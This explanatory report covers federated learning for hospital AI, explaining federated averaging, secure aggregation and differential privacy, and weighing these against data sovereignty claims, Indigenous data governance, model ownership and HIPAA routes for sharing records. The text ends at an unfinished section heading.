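# Federated medical AI across hospitals and borders: data sovereignty, privacy law and patient trust

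## How federated learning works and why hospitals are urged to use it

Federated learning is a method for training one machine-learning model on data held by several organisations without copying their records into a common database. A coordinating server sends the model to each organisation, which trains it on its own records and sends back the results for the server to combine. In medicine the participants, or sites, are mostly hospitals, and the models do tasks such as outlining a tumour on a brain scan or estimating which intensive-care patients are likely to die.

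Federated learning began as a way to improve keyboards and photo apps on mobile phones using what people typed and photographed, without uploading any of it to a data centre. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), who worked at Google, named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Medical researchers soon took up the idea, and Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues (2025) list clinical uses from 2018 onwards in *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI*. Rieke, Hancox and colleagues (2020) made the general case for medicine in *The future of digital health with federated learning*, a statement by seventeen researchers from universities, hospitals and companies, including the chip makers NVIDIA and Intel. One project they described, a federation for marking tumour boundaries, then had 30 institutions; by 2022 it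 had drawn on 71 sites across six continents. *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth* describes a more recent project that linked nine institutions in five Nordic and Baltic countries between 2022 and 2025.

### Why one hospital's records are not enough

Hospitals differ in their patients' ages and illnesses, the make of their scanners, how their laboratories report results and how their clerks code diagnoses. A model trained at one hospital can come to rely on any of these local characteristics. A single hospital may also see too few cases of a rare disease to train a model.

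Studies of intensive care models have measured how much performance drops on outside data. Researchers usually score such models by AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome (death, say) above one who did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A 2025 meta-analysis, *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, compared scores on the developers' original data with scores on outside data. The outside scores were 0.037 lower on average, equivalent to a drop from 0.80 to about 0.76. About half of the models lost more than 0.05, one lost 0.391, and a few scored higher on outside data. A review of models that predict kidney injury, *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, found drops of 0.05 to 0.1, often in models from a single centre. Only a third of the studies it covered had tested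 their models on outside patients.

It is less certain how far adding a few hospitals would solve this problem. In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, a 2025 study of three Dutch hospitals, researchers trained a model on the combined records of two hospitals and tested it at the third. It scored 5.4 percentage points below the third hospital's own model, while models trained at each of the two hospitals alone scored 6.0 and 6.8 points below. The combined model did better than the single-hospital ones, as advocates of larger datasets would expect, but the differences were small given a spread of about two points in each estimate, and the local model was still clearly better. The study pooled the hospitals' records rather than using federated learning, but the argument for including more hospitals is that they provide more varied data, which either method can use.

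### One round of federated averaging

The standard procedure, which McMahan and colleagues called federated averaging, runs in rounds. A model here is a long list of numbers called parameters, and training adjusts them so that the model's predictions fit the records better.

1. The coordinating server sends the current parameters to the sites. All of them start the round from the same model.
2. Each site trains the model on its own records. Its computer takes a batch of patients, measures the model's error on them, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this, batch after batch, for an agreed number of passes.
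3. Each site sends back its model update, meaning the changed parameters or the gradients (the directions and sizes of the adjustments), along with the number of patients it trained on.
4. The server averages the returned values, giving each site a weight in proportion to its number of patients.
5. The server sends out the averaged model and the next round begins. Training stops after a fixed number of rounds or when the model no longer improves.

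For each parameter, the fourth step is the formula

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

where $K$ is the number of sites, $n_k$ is the number of patients at site $k$, $n$ is the total across all sites, $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the value that site $k$ returns and $w_{t+1}$ is the new shared value.

For example, three hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 patients might return values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for one parameter after local training. Weighting each value by the hospital's share of patients gives a new value of 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44, compared with about 0.37 for a plain average. The largest hospital has the most influence on the result, which makes sense if every patient should count equally, but less sense if the smallest hospital is the only one that sees a particular kind of patient. Later variants of the method change the averaging or the local training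 to handle large differences between sites.

Sites can send either new values or changes, and the result is the same. If the parameter had been 0.3 when the round began, the three hospitals could have reported changes of −0.1, +0.1 and +0.2. The weighted average of those changes is +0.14, and adding it to 0.3 again gives 0.44.

Federated training exactly matches training on pooled records in one special case, where every site takes a single step per round using all its records at once. The weighted average then equals the step that one computer would have taken on the combined records. Training this way takes many rounds, so McMahan and colleagues had each participant take many steps before reporting, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. A hospital with 1,000 patients that makes five passes through its records in batches of 50 takes 100 steps per round, and one with 6,000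 patients takes 600. With multiple steps per round, the result no longer exactly matches pooled training. Rieke and colleagues point out that the more training sites do between averages, the weaker the guarantee that the procedure minimises the error over everyone's data.

McMahan and colleagues trained two neural networks to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images, and then averaged their parameters. When the networks had started from different random parameters, the average was useless, but when they had started from the same parameters, it beat both of them on the full set of images. This is why every round of federated learning starts by sending all sites the same model.

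A phone network has perhaps millions of participants and samples some of them each round, while a hospital federation has a handful, each with a large collection of data, and all of them normally take part every time. Malpetti, Scutari and colleagues (2025) report in *Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics* that an exchange is usually only a few megabytes and reaches 150 megabytes only for large image models. The sites usually hold the same kinds of information about different patients. In the rarer "vertical" form, participants such as a hospital and an insurer hold different information about the same people.

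### What leaves the hospital and what stays

At the end of each round, a hospital sends out its model update and its patient count. The scans, laboratory results, doctors' notes, names and dates of birth stay on machines the hospital controls. Each hospital also receives the combined model, which the other hospitals' records have helped to shape. When training ends, the finished model goes to whoever will use it.

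An update still derives from patient records. It can never hold more information than they do, and McMahan and colleagues expected it to hold much less, though they added that participants must place some trust in the server. Much of the legal argument depends on how much an outsider could recover from an update. In practice, developers also cannot open a patient's record to see why the model got that patient wrong, as Rieke and colleagues acknowledge. The hospitals have to agree on formats and definitions beforehand, because nobody can clean up the combined data afterwards.

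### Pooling, federated queries and secure environments

Several other arrangements also let researchers learn from many hospitals' records, and people often talk about them as if they were the same thing.

| Arrangement | Where the records are during the analysis | What moves | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | In one central database | Copies of the records | Any analysis or model |
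| Federated learning | At each site | The model goes in and model updates come out, over many rounds | A shared model |
| Federated query | At each site | A question goes in and statistics come out | Counts, averages or other summary figures |
| Secure environment | In a controlled computing space | Researchers' code goes in and checked results come out | Results that the operator has approved for release |

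Pooling data in one database is the traditional method. It gives researchers the most freedom, because they can inspect the data, correct errors and try new ideas without asking every hospital to run anything. It also creates the greatest exposure, because one custodian is responsible for protecting all the data.

A federated query uses a network much like the one federated learning needs, but places fewer demands on it. A researcher might ask how many patients on a certain drug later had a stroke, and each hospital's computer runs the count and returns a number. *Federated Networks for Distributed Analysis of Health Data* (Hallock, Marshall and colleagues, 2021) describes the Personal Health Train, a Dutch design in which queries travel like trains to "stations" that hold the data, and Vantage6, open-source software that implements it. In their account, federated learning is one use of such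 a network, in which the visiting program is a model and comes back altered. The distinction between federation and pooling is not always clear in practice. Hallock and colleagues note that the Personal Health Train might have to copy data into a temporary cloud environment for demanding methods such as deep learning.

In a secure environment, the researcher goes to the data. UK Biobank, a research collection of volunteers' health and genetic data, runs one in which approved researchers work and results are checked before release. British operators commonly follow the "Five Safes", which *An empirical assessment of differential privacy in real-world observational data* lists as safe people, projects, settings, data and outputs. Some secure environments hold pooled data. Others leave records with the institutions until an analysis is authorised and then transfer the relevant part, so the records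 still move, unlike in federated learning. Malpetti and colleagues frame the choice as one between a single trusted body with strong computers and strict rules, and a consortium whose members must each supply the computing power and enforce the rules themselves.

### Secure aggregation and differential privacy

In plain federated averaging, the coordinating server can see every hospital's update. Two techniques reduce what that server, or anyone who later obtains the model, can learn, and each protects against a different threat.

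Secure aggregation uses cryptography to let the server see only the combined updates, not those of any single site. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a version that works because the server needs only totals. In the worked example, it needs the sum of each site's patient count times its parameter value, which is 200 + 1,200 + 3,000 = 4,400, and the total number of patients, 10,000. Dividing the first total by the second gives 0.44.

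Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts. Suppose the first and second hospitals agree on 700, the first and third on 250, and the second and third on 900. The first sends 200 + 700 + 250 = 1,150, the second sends 1,200 − 700 + 900 = 1,400, and the third sends 3,000 − 250 − 900 = 1,850. The server adds these and gets 4,400, because each secret number is added once and subtracted once. The hospitals hide their patient counts in the same way. In the real protocol, the secrets come from a large fixed range and the sums wrap round like hours on a clock, so each masked figure looks completely random.

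The scheme fails if a participant drops out, because its partners' masks no longer cancel. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore had each participant split its secrets into shares and distribute them among the others, so that enough of the others together could remove the leftover masks. But a server that wrongly declared a slow participant missing could then collect the shares and unmask that participant's figures. To prevent this, they added a second mask to every figure and a rule that the other participants will help remove either mask but never both. They assume that all participants follow the protocol honestly and that only the server might try to cheat. Secure aggregation also hides less in a small group. With two hospitals, each can work out the other's contribution from the combined model and its own figures, if it knows how many patients the other has.

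Nor does hiding the separate updates limit what the finished model gives away. Differential privacy addresses that. It is a mathematical limit, achieved by adding noise, on how much one person's record can change what someone releases. A randomised procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record, and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

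The inequality compares training the model with a certain patient's record and training it without that record. It limits how much more likely any result can be in one case than in the other, and $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) sets that limit. At 0, the record makes no difference. At 0.1, a result can be up to about 10% more likely with the record than without it, and at 1, up to about 2.7 times as likely. The small term $\delta$ allows for a slight chance that the limit fails. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, advise keeping $\delta$ below one divided by the number of records.

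Epsilon also limits how confident an attacker can become that a patient's record was in the training data. Leaving $\delta$ aside, if an attacker initially sees a 50% chance that it was, an epsilon of 1 means that nothing about the model can justify raising that estimate above 73%. An epsilon of 10 allows it to reach 99.995%. These are worst-case limits, and real attacks may fall well short of them, but at an epsilon of 10 the formula alone guarantees very little privacy.

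Abadi and colleagues train a model this way by computing the adjustment from each record, shrinking any that exceeds a fixed size, averaging them and adding random noise. Without the shrinking, one unusual patient could change the model by any amount. Each step uses up some privacy, and an accounting method adds up the total. In one of their examples, 10,000 steps with a given amount of noise came to an epsilon of 1.26 by their new method and 9.34 by the older one. The new figure is lower because the method proves a tighter limit on the privacy loss from the same training. A reported epsilon therefore means little without the accounting method used to calculate it.

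The protection also depends on what counts as one record. *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures* (2018) distinguishes protecting a single training example from protecting everything one user contributed. If a patient has ten scans in the dataset, the first kind protects any one scan, while the second protects all ten together.

In a federation the sites can add the noise themselves. *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a version in which each participant adds a little noise to its own update, so that the total is enough to protect the combined model even if the server is malicious. The noise reduces accuracy, and in medicine the loss can be large. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep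 learning*, reviewed 74 studies and found that performance was often clinically acceptable at an epsilon near 10 but fell substantially near 1. One brain-scan model in their review went from 90.1% accuracy without noise to 90% at an epsilon of 10 and 81.6% at 1. A model for skin images fell from 69% to 61% at 10, and to about 43% at 3. Losses were greatest with small datasets, and several studies found that the noise widened the gaps in accuracy between groups of patients. Medical models thus mostly still work at an epsilon near 10, but the formal privacy guarantee at that level is weak.

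### The argument for federation

Advocates use two legal terms when they urge hospitals to adopt federated learning. Protected health information is individually identifiable health information held by organisations covered by the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Personal data, under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is information relating to an identified or identifiable person.

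Advocates of federated learning tend to make their case in pieces, some in technical papers and some in appeals to hospital managers or patients. The combined argument is as follows.

1. **Law keeps hospitals from pooling records.** Hoang (2025), in *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI*, a master's dissertation, gives a typical version: HIPAA and the GDPR set requirements that "often preclude" the central collection on which conventional training depends.
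2. **Model updates are not patient data.** They are lists of parameters or gradients, with no names, scans or notes in them, and with suitable safeguards nobody can practically turn them back into records.
3. **So nothing regulated crosses a border.** A hospital in one country can help to train a model with hospitals in another, because the records stay at home and only updates travel.
4. **Hospitals that refuse to pool will join.** Rieke and colleagues write that they "can remain in full control and possession of their patient data", and can see who has had access to it.
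5. **Patients who object to sharing will accept.** Rieke and colleagues expect federation to make people readier to contribute, since their data remain with their own institution, which can withdraw access.
6. **So better models are built and used.** With more hospitals taking part, models learn from larger and more varied groups of patients, work in more places, and reach people with rare diseases or far from a major hospital.

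The third premise depends on the second. The fourth and fifth are predictions about how institutions and people will behave, which no statute can settle. The sixth requires hospitals both to contribute to a model and to use it.

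## What data sovereignty means, and who holds it

Data sovereignty is the authority to decide who may use data and for what. Promoters of federated learning often say it preserves this authority because every site keeps its own records. *Development and Design of FLKit* (2026), which describes a toolkit for researchers planning their first federated project, makes this claim. Busby, Rabindran and colleagues also make it in *Federated learning for biobank data at the CMU-NVIDIA Hackathon*, a post on Amazon's cloud-computing blog. The claim is hard to assess unless it specifies whose authority is preserved. Governments, hospitals, communities and patients can all claim a say over the same record, and keeping it in the hospital protects some of their claims much more than others.

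### Four claims on the same record

A state claims authority over data about its residents. It can require hospitals to store records inside the country, or to get approval before sending them abroad. The Federated European Genome-phenome Archive, a network that gives researchers access to human genetic data, grew partly out of rules like these. EMBL, the European laboratory that helps run it, explains that a single archive could no longer serve everyone as countries tightened their laws, so national branches now hold the data. Some writers also frame the national claim in political terms. *Cognitive sovereignty and decolonial public health* presents federated learning as the reversal of a colonial pattern in which poorer countries' data flow to richer ones, because the algorithm is sent to the poorer countries for training and the records stay there.

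A hospital claims control of the records it keeps. It wants to choose which projects may use them and to be able to end that use. Federation serves this claim best, since the hospital runs the computer that trains the model on its records and can switch it off.

A community claims authority over data about its members as a group. A tribal nation, for example, may want to decide whether anyone may study its members' genes. Individual consent cannot settle that, because what researchers learn from the members who agree also affects those who refuse.

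Finally, patients claim a say over their own records, including the chance to refuse or change their minds. Jacquemin (2026) writes in *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning* that the question of whether federation gives individuals more say is underexplored.

All four claims differ from privacy, which concerns who learns what about a person. A hospital can keep every record secret and still use the records for something its patients would have refused. A tribe can choose to give up some privacy by publishing statistics about its members' health. The claims also differ from ownership, which is a property right. A hospital that owns its servers may have no right to sell the data on them. Storage location is a separate matter too, and is important mainly because courts and police can reach machines on their own territory, though they can sometimes reach machines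 elsewhere.

### When the claims conflict

Even with federated learning, a country can have medical records on its soil without having sole authority over them. If a hospital rents storage in a local data centre from a foreign company, that company must also obey the law of its home country. The US CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, lets US authorities use a warrant or similar order to demand data that a provider under US jurisdiction controls, wherever the provider stores it. Encryption helps if only the hospital has the keys, but training software ordinarily has to read the records unencrypted, and the hospital may also be renting the computer that runs it.

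Suppose hospitals in ten countries train a model together, and a company in one of those countries owns it. All ten states have kept their records within their borders, and every hospital still controls its own. The company can still set the price, choose which diseases to work on next, and refuse to sell the model in the other nine countries. If authority over data includes authority over what people make from the data, those nine states have lost part of that authority, and rules about where data are stored would not have prevented the loss.

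A hospital can also agree to a project that its patients would reject. Hatherley and colleagues imagine a patient, James, with a history of body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. He discovers that his records are helping to train a system that scores people's attractiveness before and after nose surgery. When he complains, an administrator tells him that the hospital did not need his consent because federated learning does not share data with third parties. Even if that is legally correct, keeping the records at the hospital does not address James's objection to what they are used for.

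In the 1990s the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave DNA samples to Arizona State University researchers for a study of diabetes. The journalist Hult recounts in *South Dakota tribes seek restoration of federal support* that a tribal member at the university learned in 2003 that researchers had also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and theories of migration. The tribe had not agreed to these uses. It sued and eventually received $700,000.

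Those studies could harm the tribe without identifying any of its members. A finding about inbreeding reflects on everyone in a small community, including people who never gave a sample. Jacquemin points out that groups can face discrimination and damaging inferences even when the data remain anonymous. Federation among research institutions would not have prevented the harm, because the university already held the samples and could have run the new studies on its own machines. Differential privacy would not have helped much either, because it is designed to let researchers find patterns across the whole group.

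*Federated Computing as Code (FCaC)* (2026) proposes a technical response that attaches the rules to the computation. An authorised body issues a digital permit that limits the datasets, dates and purposes a request may cover, and the hospital's system checks the permit before running anything. This comes closer than local storage to what James and the Havasupai wanted. But a permit enforces the limits its issuer chooses, and in the paper's healthcare example authority starts with the hospitals.

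### Indigenous data sovereignty and the CARE principles

Indigenous peoples have worked out the community claim in the most detail, and past research gave them reason to. *Indigenous Data Sovereignty in Genomics and Human Genetics* notes that researchers collected and reused much of the existing genetic data about Indigenous peoples without their informed consent, or without returning any benefit to them. Calac, McMann and colleagues (2026), in *Health technology design considerations specific to Indigenous Data Sovereignty and implementation science*, define Indigenous data sovereignty as a nation's right to govern the collection, ownership and application of its own data.

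American tribes are nations in the literal sense. *Using Indigenous Standards to Implement the CARE Principles* explains that they grant citizenship as other nation states do, and that citizenship differs from both genetic ancestry and how people describe themselves. A researcher who gets consent from a few hundred people with Native ancestry therefore doesn't have the consent of any tribe.

Two sets of principles spell out what this authority involves. The First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada developed OCAP, which stands for ownership, control, access and possession. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026) summarises it as a requirement that communities have all four over data about their peoples. The CARE principles are more international, and the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019) sets them out under four headings:

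- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples should gain from the data, and any value that others create from the data should benefit their communities equitably.
- Authority to control: the people whom the data concern should govern their use.
- Responsibility: those who work with the data should account for how their work supports Indigenous self-determination.
- Ethics: Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing should come first throughout the life of the data, including later uses.

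The alliance wrote CARE to complement FAIR, an earlier set of principles under which scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE adds principles about the people behind the data. *Operationalizing the CARE and FAIR Principles for Indigenous data futures* (Carroll, Herczog and colleagues, 2021) argues for applying the two together. For example, a catalogue might list a dataset along with whom researchers must ask before using it.

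CARE is a general guide, and the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) gives priority to communities' own standards. Some communities have written such standards. For example, *Promoting self-determined Indigenous data governance in Canada* presents principles for health research by and about the Métis.

Indigenous data standards can be hard to enforce. Calac and colleagues point out that a federally recognised tribe's authority over data generally ends at the borders of its land, unless a statute or court ruling extends it. About 78% of people who identify as American Indian or Alaska Native live outside tribal lands, according to *Using Indigenous Standards to Implement the CARE Principles*. Most of them presumably see doctors at hospitals that no tribe governs. Participants in *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection* described a collective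 responsibility that extends beyond a tribe's own citizens to other Indigenous people. The principle is attractive but does not specify whose permission a city hospital should seek.

### Federated learning for Indigenous genomic data

*Federated learning and Indigenous genomic data sovereignty* (Boscarino, Cartwright and colleagues, 2022) starts from the problem that genetic datasets contain few Indigenous people, so models built on them may work less well for Indigenous patients. The usual remedy is to share more data openly, which takes decisions about the data away from the communities. The paper suggests that federated learning "may facilitate" secure sharing with a community's consent. This proposal assumes that the community is in a position to give or refuse consent.

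One of the authors, the geneticist Krystal Tsosie, later led an attempt to build such a system. The Data for Indigenous Implementations, Interventions and Innovations Tribal Data Repository, or D4I, began with COVID-19 research funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIH's *Announcing the Launch of the RADx Tribal Data Repository* names Stanford University as the main recipient and the Native BioData Consortium, an Indigenous-led laboratory on the Cheyenne River Reservation in South Dakota, as project and research director.

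ASU News' *Professor creates 'a safe harbor' for Indigenous data* (2025) describes a protected repository for federally funded data from tribal nations. Tribes that have their own repositories can connect them and keep control. Panels of tribal experts vote on researchers' requests, and the team worked for months with tribal nations' lawyers to fit the rules to tribal law. The team also replaced the language of ownership with that of stewardship. The design combines federation with some pooling, under a custodian that answers to the communities. This kind of pooling could give a tribe more authority over its data than a federation of outside hospitals would.

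D4I has not yet shown that federated training works on tribal data. Hult reports that the team connected servers in South Dakota and Wisconsin, partly to keep data out of the cloud, and produced 82 contract templates and related documents. The NIH, which had argued with the team over who would own the data, cut off the funding in March 2025 along with other COVID-19 grants. The South Dakota laboratory had spent about a third of its share of roughly $3 million. Joseph Yracheta, who runs the laboratory, told Hult that they "built the box" but never reached the important part, persuading tribes to trust it with data. *Sovereign By Design*, a 2025 conference talk by Tsosie, presented a demonstration in which tribal nations could use federated models, but its abstract reports no training results.

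*Development of a Blockchain-Based Platform to Enable Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (Mackey, 2026), from the same laboratory, describes a prototype in which community representatives vote on research requests and can grant or revoke access. Each community can set its own voting thresholds. Software enforces the decision and records it on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can quietly alter, while sensitive data stay in a separate database. Federated learning lacks this way for communities to make and enforce decisions. A community could use the platform with a federated network or a pooled archive, though revoking access would not by itself remove what a finished model had already learned.

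### What local storage gives a community

Federated learning gives a tribe a lot of control over its data if the tribe runs its own site. Outsiders never receive a copy, so they can't keep reusing the data for years under an old consent form, a practice Tsosie told ASU News she had seen as a trainee. Anyone with a new research question has to ask the tribe again. If the Havasupai had held their own samples and data this way, the schizophrenia study could not have gone ahead without their permission.

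If a university hospital holds the records, the tribe gains much less. Local storage bears on only one of the four OCAP requirements, possession, and here the hospital has possession and also decides which projects to join. Keeping data where they are can even work against sovereignty. *Rectifying Genocidal Data Stewardship* discusses the case for state and federal health agencies to give tribes the data they hold, and adds that tribes need to share data with one another to get large enough samples. Both would require moving records. ASU News mentions a small tribe in North Dakota that needed more ambulances but had no local figures to support a grant application. Training a model in a distant hospital would not have produced those figures.

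Federated averaging also gives small communities little influence over the shared model. A tribal clinic with 500 patients in a federation of 100,000 has a weight of 0.5% in each average. If its patients differ from everyone else's, the model may barely reflect them, even though the clinic was invited because such patients were missing from earlier datasets. Developers can raise the clinic's weight, but Hatherley and colleagues warn that this may make the model worse at other sites. Combining communities doesn't automatically solve the problem either. *A systematic review of responsible stewardship of research and health data* warns that pooling many tribes' data can lead researchers to apply one community's results to another on the basis of race alone. A federated model that treats "Native American" as a single category would invite the same mistake.

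### Who owns the trained model

Health records are valuable to developers because of what a model can learn from them. Training puts part of that value into the model's parameters, and whoever holds the parameters can use, adapt or sell the model without going back to the sites that hold the records. A hospital or community with full control of its records but no rights in the model has therefore given up much of its control over how that value is used.

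*Decoding the genomic symphony* describes concerns about "knowledge colonialism", in which data are taken and knowledge is not returned. It recommends federated learning as an answer because only model parameters are shared. But the parameters are the knowledge gained from the data, so if a foreign company keeps them, that knowledge is still not returned, even though the data stay where they are.

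This argument gives the contributors a good claim to some rights in the model, but a weaker claim to all of them. Training does not use up records, so a hospital can later contribute the same ones to a rival model. Each site also receives the shared model during training, although this does not license it to treat patients with the model. The developer may have paid for the engineering, clinical testing and regulatory approval, and may be liable if the model fails.

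Several arrangements are possible, and a consortium can combine them.

| Arrangement | Who can license or sell the model | What contributors could receive | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company or institution owns it | The owner | A fee, a royalty, or free or cheaper use | Contributors depend on what they negotiated |
| The sites own it jointly | The sites, under agreed rules | A share of income and decisions | One member may be able to block a sale |
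| A separate body holds it for the members | That body | Votes, use of the model and a share of any surplus | Someone must fund it, and communities need seats |
| Open release | Nobody exclusively | Free use, like everyone else | No control over later uses |

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) favours collective arrangements and considers health the natural setting for them, since hospitals that cannot pool records can still train models together. It also recognises that open access can conflict with community authority, as with language data, whose use a community may legitimately restrict. The same reasoning applies to genetic data. If a model were released openly, a tribe could use it freely but could not stop someone from adapting it to estimate who "counts" as Native American.

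Few examples of actual terms are public. The 71-site tumour project released its combined model for other researchers to use. In *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth*, Peltonen and Chomutare ask who would hold the rights to a model trained at six institutions in five countries, a question they leave unresolved after three years of running the Nordic-Baltic network. In their view, existing proposals either ignore intellectual property or offer simple answers that a university's technology transfer office, which handles patents and licences, would reject. Hatherley and colleagues report a related worry that hospitals may "pay double", first with their data and then with a fee to use the result.

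Sharing income fairly is difficult even among willing partners. Suppose the three hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 patients earn €1 million from a licence. Dividing it by patient numbers gives them €100,000, €300,000 and €600,000. If only the smallest hospital has patients with a certain rare disease, that division may badly undervalue its contribution. A more exact method, the Shapley value from game theory, averages how much each member improves the result across every possible combination of members. This requires training and comparing models for seven combinations with three hospitals, and for 511 with nine. The members would also need to agree on what counts as an improvement, and nobody can inspect all the data to see whose work was careless.

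Contracts can largely settle these issues for hospitals. A medical federation has a small number of known members who must sign agreements anyway. Those agreements can guarantee free use at every site, limit the price, ban certain uses, and require any buyer to honour the same conditions. Contracts can serve communities too. *Genetic research with Indigenous Peoples*, which draws on 42 interviews with tribal leaders, researchers and others, describes agreements as one way to put Indigenous governance into effect. Calac and colleagues consider them particularly useful for tribes that lack federal recognition and so cannot rely on the legal powers it brings.

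However, a contract mainly protects the people who negotiate it. Patients and communities are seldom parties to an agreement between hospitals and a developer, so they get whatever the hospital thought to ask for. Calac and colleagues observe that an advisory group's published advice for All of Us, a large NIH research programme, did not detail how communities would share the benefits or what would prevent the sale of their genetic data. Hospitals also have more bargaining power before training, when they can refuse to take part unless they get the terms they want. Once the developer has the finished model, a hospital can withhold only its future updates.

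## What privacy law lets hospitals do with records, pooled or federated

HIPAA, the GDPR and institutional policies restrict the pooling of hospital records, but US law gives hospitals several ways to pool them for research, and European law gives them some too, though these vary by country. The case for federated learning starts from the stronger claim that the law keeps hospitals from pooling records. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues, 2026) says that these laws and policies "restrict or prohibit" the central collection of health data. Many of the restrictions also apply to a hospital that trains a model on its own records and sends out only parameters.

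### How HIPAA lets hospitals share records

HIPAA binds health plans, nearly all hospitals and doctors, and the contractors who handle records for them. Its Privacy Rule, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes and enforces, sets out when they may use or disclose protected health information. HHS's guidance page *Research* defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", a definition that covers most model building that ends in a publication. Hospitals can use or release de-identified records freely, but they need a specific legal route for other records.

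One route is to ask patients to sign an authorisation. Researchers running clinical trials usually do this, since they meet the patients anyway and can include the authorisation in the trial consent form. Asking is much less practical for a model trained on 100,000 past admissions, because some of those patients have died or moved, and the ones who reply may differ medically from the ones who don't.

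For studies of old records, researchers often ask an institutional review board, a committee that reviews research on people, to waive the need for patients' authorisation. A privacy board, which considers only privacy, can also grant the waiver. The board must find that the study poses no more than a minimal risk to privacy, and that researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver or without protected health information. To show minimal risk, researchers need a plan to protect identifiers, a plan to destroy them as early as possible, and written assurances against other uses. One board's decision can serve several hospitals. HHS's *Research Uses and Disclosures* confirms that a hospital may reasonably rely on a researcher's documents showing a waiver, but the hospital can still insist on a review by its own board.

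A hospital can share a limited data set without authorisation or a waiver. It removes names, street addresses, phone numbers, medical record numbers and other direct identifiers, but can leave in dates, towns and postcodes. The recipient signs a data use agreement that states what it may do with the data and who may see them. It also promises to safeguard the data, report any misuse, hold its subcontractors to the same terms, and never try to identify or contact anyone. A limited data set is still protected health information, but it spares the hospital some record-keeping. When patients ask for a list of certain disclosures of their records over the past six years, the hospital must include those made under a waiver but not limited data sets.

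Hospitals can also use records for "health care operations", the work of running and improving their services. The definition in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, includes quality assessment and improvement, as long as obtaining generalisable knowledge is not the primary purpose of any resulting study. A hospital could therefore train a model on its own records to improve its own care without asking patients or a board. Hospitals that belong to an "organized health care arrangement", for instance because they review the quality of care together, can share records for the arrangement's operations, under a provision reproduced in FindLaw's *Uses and disclosures to carry out treatment, payment, or health care operations*.

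Unrelated hospitals can hire the same business associate, a contractor that handles protected health information on a hospital's behalf. HIPAA's privacy regulations expressly provide for one form of pooling, "data aggregation", in which the contractor combines several clients' records to analyse their operations (*HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, annotated by the law firm Bricker Graydon). Even with a contract, the hospitals still need a lawful purpose, and the contractor can't use identifiable records to develop its own product.

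Whether a project counts as operations or research depends on its purpose, which can change. Hospitals might build a model for their own wards and then find that it works well enough to publish. Commenters raised this problem when HHS was drafting the rule, according to Bricker Graydon, and HHS advised hospitals to document the change of purpose. A company that plans from the start to sell the model elsewhere would struggle to describe the project as the hospitals' operations.

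HIPAA generally bars hospitals from selling protected health information without patients' authorisation, though for research they may charge up to the cost of preparing and sending it. If a company pays a hospital to train a model locally, and the model updates are not protected health information, the hospital has arguably not made a sale. This may make federation more attractive to hospital managers but look like a loophole to patients.

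Federally funded research must also follow the Common Rule, which protects people who take part in studies or whose identifiable information researchers use. The rule may add little to HIPAA for record studies, because a revision that took effect in 2019 exempts much research on existing records whose use HIPAA already governs. A non-exempt study at several US sites must normally use a single review board for all of them. State laws can be stricter than HIPAA, and records of addiction treatment have their own federal rules.

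### Recent and proposed changes to HIPAA

HIPAA's Security Rule covers electronic records, whether they are in a pooled database or on a training computer inside a hospital. HHS proposed a major revision in January 2025. Its main requirements, listed in Higgins and Hafkey's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026), include stronger encryption and login checks, an inventory of equipment, annual penetration tests (simulated break-ins), and yearly written proof that business associates have certain safeguards in place. The proposal drew nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. The government had projected final action for May 2026 and now projects July 2027. Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) cautions that such dates are planning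 estimates, and the existing rule applies in the meantime. If HHS adopts the revision, a federation of ten hospitals would have to inventory and test ten training computers, while a pooled project would have to secure one central system that would be a far more attractive target for attackers.

In November 2026, HHS finalised changes to the Privacy Rule that cut the time hospitals have to answer patients' requests for their own records from 30 days to 15 (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). The Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives the effective date as 19 January 2027 and the aims as better care coordination and patient access. These aims have little to do with the choice between pooling and federation.

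### Why local training needs permission under HIPAA

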